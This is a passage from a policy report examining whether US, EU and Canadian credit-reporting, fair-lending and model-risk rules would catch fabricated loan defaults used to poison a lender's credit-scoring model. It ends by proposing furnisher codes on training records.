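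A bank would probably still class a large credit bureau as higher-risk, because an outage there could stop the bank from lending. The bank might then focus on backup arrangements. The proposal's examples of what to examine before choosing a supplier, as quoted in National Law Review's *New Proposed Risk Management Guidance*, include the supplier's finances, staff, insurance and information security, but not the accuracy of the data it sells.

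The bank's review would not cover a sham company that reports loans to a bureau, because the company has no business arrangement with the bank. The bank would rely on the bureau to vet its furnishers. A supplier's partner, such as the one the hackers first broke into in the 700Credit case, would fall outside the review for the same reason. The 2023 guidance has stricter written requirements, but an audit of a supplier would expose false loans only if the auditors checked whether some of the loans were real.

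### Accuracy duties in US credit-reporting law

Unlike the guidance, the Fair Credit Reporting Act is binding. A bureau preparing a consumer report must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". Furnishers must not report information that they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is inaccurate. They must also correct errors they discover and keep written policies on accuracy. If a consumer disputes an entry, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must delete whatever it cannot verify.

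A furnisher that invents defaults breaks this law, but the law does not ensure that anyone will look for the false entries. A bureau with reasonable procedures meets its duty even if it misses one. Investigations usually start with a dispute, so the law works better against false defaults in real people's files than against invented borrowers. The CFPB can also examine a bureau's procedures on its own initiative, as it did before its order against Equifax.

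The Act is mainly about reports on identifiable consumers, so it applies poorly to data used to train models. If a supplier removes the names from a file of old loans and sells it for building models, it is doubtful whether the accuracy duty covers it. The Act also places no general duty on lenders to check the bureau data they use.

### Reasons for refusal

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must tell her the specific reasons or inform her that she can ask for them. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be factors that the model actually scored, and the lender must disclose a main factor even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against her.

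One method the commentary accepts is to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. In the worked example, the area adds 1.56 to a resident's log-odds of default but only about 0.03 to the average applicant's, because about 2% of applicants live there. Another feature would rank higher only if it alone made her odds of default more than 4.6 times the average applicant's. A resident who would have been approved if she lived elsewhere is unlikely to have such a feature, so her notice would probably give her postal area as the first reason.

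She could do little with this information. Her own credit file is correct, so she has no entry to dispute, and the false defaults are in files she has no right to see. The notice would also be accurate, since the refusal really was based on where she lives.

The notices would be more useful to the lender, which can count the reasons across all of them. In the earlier comparison of old and new models, refusals in one area rose from 420 to 840, and most of the extra notices would list postal area. From the count, staff would know which feature to investigate, but not whether the defaults were real. The count would be harder to interpret if a decision tree had learned to penalise the area's self-employed residents, because the notices might list postal area and employment type as separate reasons.

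Regulation B also requires a lender that uses applicants' age as a feature to have a statistically sound model and revalidate it periodically. The lender may develop the model from loan histories it obtained elsewhere, but if it could not validate the model on its own loans at first, it must do so once it has enough of them. This helps because an outside attacker cannot falsify the outcomes of the lender's own loans. However, revalidation is meant to maintain the model's overall predictive ability, and a model that is wrong about 2% of borrowers could easily pass.

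### Fair-lending tests

US law prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Postal area and self-employment are not on the list, so residents of an area with poisoned records would have a claim only if the refusals also harmed a protected group. Lawyers call this disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group and the lender either cannot justify the rule or could have met its needs in a less harmful way.

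Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give such cases a low priority, and the OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact that July. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing it from Regulation B. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the law allows them. Some states also have their own rules.

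Lenders therefore have less reason to run these tests than they did two years ago. The tests would be unreliable for finding false records anyway, because the fictional lender met the four-fifths rule even when it refused everyone in the poisoned area.

If a larger attack made the lender fail the test, the lender would have to justify using postal area, and it could do so by citing the recorded defaults, including the false ones. If it searched for a less discriminatory model, it would find that dropping postal area lowered accuracy on those same records. A claimant's expert might ask where the defaults came from, but the test does not require anyone to check.

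### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. It is less clear whether a plain logistic regression counts as an AI system under the Act. The main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. A bank that builds its own model is the provider, while a bank that buys one relies mostly on the vendor to meet these duties. A bureau that only sells the training records is not the provider.

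Article 10 requires the provider to manage its training data properly, which includes documenting how it collected the data and where they came from, examining them for possible bias, and identifying gaps. The data must be representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. The provider must also take account of the geographical setting in which it will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires.

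A lender could compare default rates by source and find the false loans only if "where they came from" means the furnisher of each record, not just the name of the bureau. The examination for bias targets discrimination and risks to fundamental rights, so it might not lead a lender to test a postal area.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, the security measures must include ways to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning. A lender would therefore have to at least consider data poisoning. But the Act does not specify a method, so a lender might install a filter such as TRIM, which would miss the false defaults in the worked example.

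Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased output affects the data it later learns from. A lender creates such a loop when it refuses residents and then never sees whether they would have repaid. The provision applies only to systems that keep learning after they go into use, and it is unclear whether it covers a lender that retrains its model every six months and tests each version first.

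Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. A model already in use when the rules begin to apply will be exempt until its design changes significantly. Routine retraining on new records may not count as such a change, so a poisoned model could remain exempt for years.

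### Canada

Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has issued a guideline on model risk, E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, in proportion to their size and risks, and covers AI models and models from outside vendors. OSFI expects the data behind a model to be accurate, representative and traceable. As in the EU, whether tracing the data would expose false loans depends on how far back an institution has to trace it. The guideline does not require institutions to verify individual loans.

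OSFI, Canada's finance department and the Global Risk Institute also held a forum on AI security on 28 May 2025, with 56 experts from banks, insurers, technology firms, universities and government. According to OSFI's *FIFAI II*, 56% of participants listed vetting outside vendors among their top three internal obstacles to managing AI-related security risks. Only the speed of AI development ranked higher, at 60%.

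These percentages come from a few dozen people, some of them regulators, and the "vendors" are mainly firms that supply AI models and services. The result shows that vetting is hard but provides little evidence about credit data in particular. The organisers' report mentions data poisoning once, as a threat to banks' internal models. When participants chose the sector's most acute AI-related security problems, 71% named social engineering (tricking staff into harmful actions) and 10% named attacks on models.

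### Prescriptive checks or flexible guidance

Participants in the Canadian forum discussed standard contract terms with audit rights, independent security tests of outside models, mandatory transparency about data, and a list of certified suppliers approved jointly by industry and regulators. These were workshop proposals, and OSFI has not adopted them as rules.

US agencies are moving in the other direction. They argue that the detailed examples in the 2023 guidance became checklists and implied "an impossible goal of risk elimination", quoted in Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). A bank that reviews every supplier the same way has less time for the few that could do real damage.

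The banking industry mostly agrees, but it did not ask for such a large change. In May, four trade groups for banks and financial technology firms wrote that large-scale revisions were unnecessary and that the agencies should keep "sufficiently detailed expectations" on diligence and contracts. ICBA's *Financial Services Industry Outlines Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* (2026) lists their recommendations. The groups also want examiners to stop criticising banks for lacking information that dominant suppliers refuse to sell, and to give continuous monitoring more weight than complete paperwork at the start of a contract.

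Their point about monitoring applies to the worked example, where the supplier could have passed any review when the lender signed the contract because the false loans began to arrive later. A prescriptive rule can also require the wrong check. If lenders had to verify 100 randomly chosen training records before each retraining, the fictional lender would have only about a 22% chance of finding any of the 250 false defaults. A lender free to choose could instead check a few defaults in the area with the sudden rise.

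But flexible guidance relies on the lender's view of what matters, and the people harmed by false records are mostly applicants it has turned away. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A lender that ranks risks by how much money it could lose would put false defaults in one postal area near the bottom, and examiners who defer to its judgement would have little reason to object. This seems the strongest argument for some firm requirement.

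Small lenders also have little bargaining power. A small lender that asks a national bureau to identify the furnisher behind every training record will probably not get the information, and under the flexible approach it can accept the risk and keep using the data. If all lenders had to obtain that information, the bureaus would have to provide it or lose the business. Banks sometimes want more from suppliers, too. *ABA offers recommendations for improving third-party supervision* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reports that the American Bankers Association recommended steps in January that service providers should take.

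US agencies are also willing to pressure some suppliers directly. Alongside the September proposal, three of them issued a tougher statement on core processors, the companies that run many small banks' account systems. National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes the two documents together as loosening expectations for banks and taking a more assertive stance towards a few dominant vendors. The statement does not specifically cover credit bureaus, but their customers depend on them in a similar way.

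The two sides disagree less about a narrow rule than about long checklists. Supervisors could require bureaus to label every record they sell for training with a code that stands for the furnisher but doesn't reveal its name. Lenders could then compare default rates by source and decide for themselves which loans to verify. This should cost little, because bureaus already know which furnisher sent each record.
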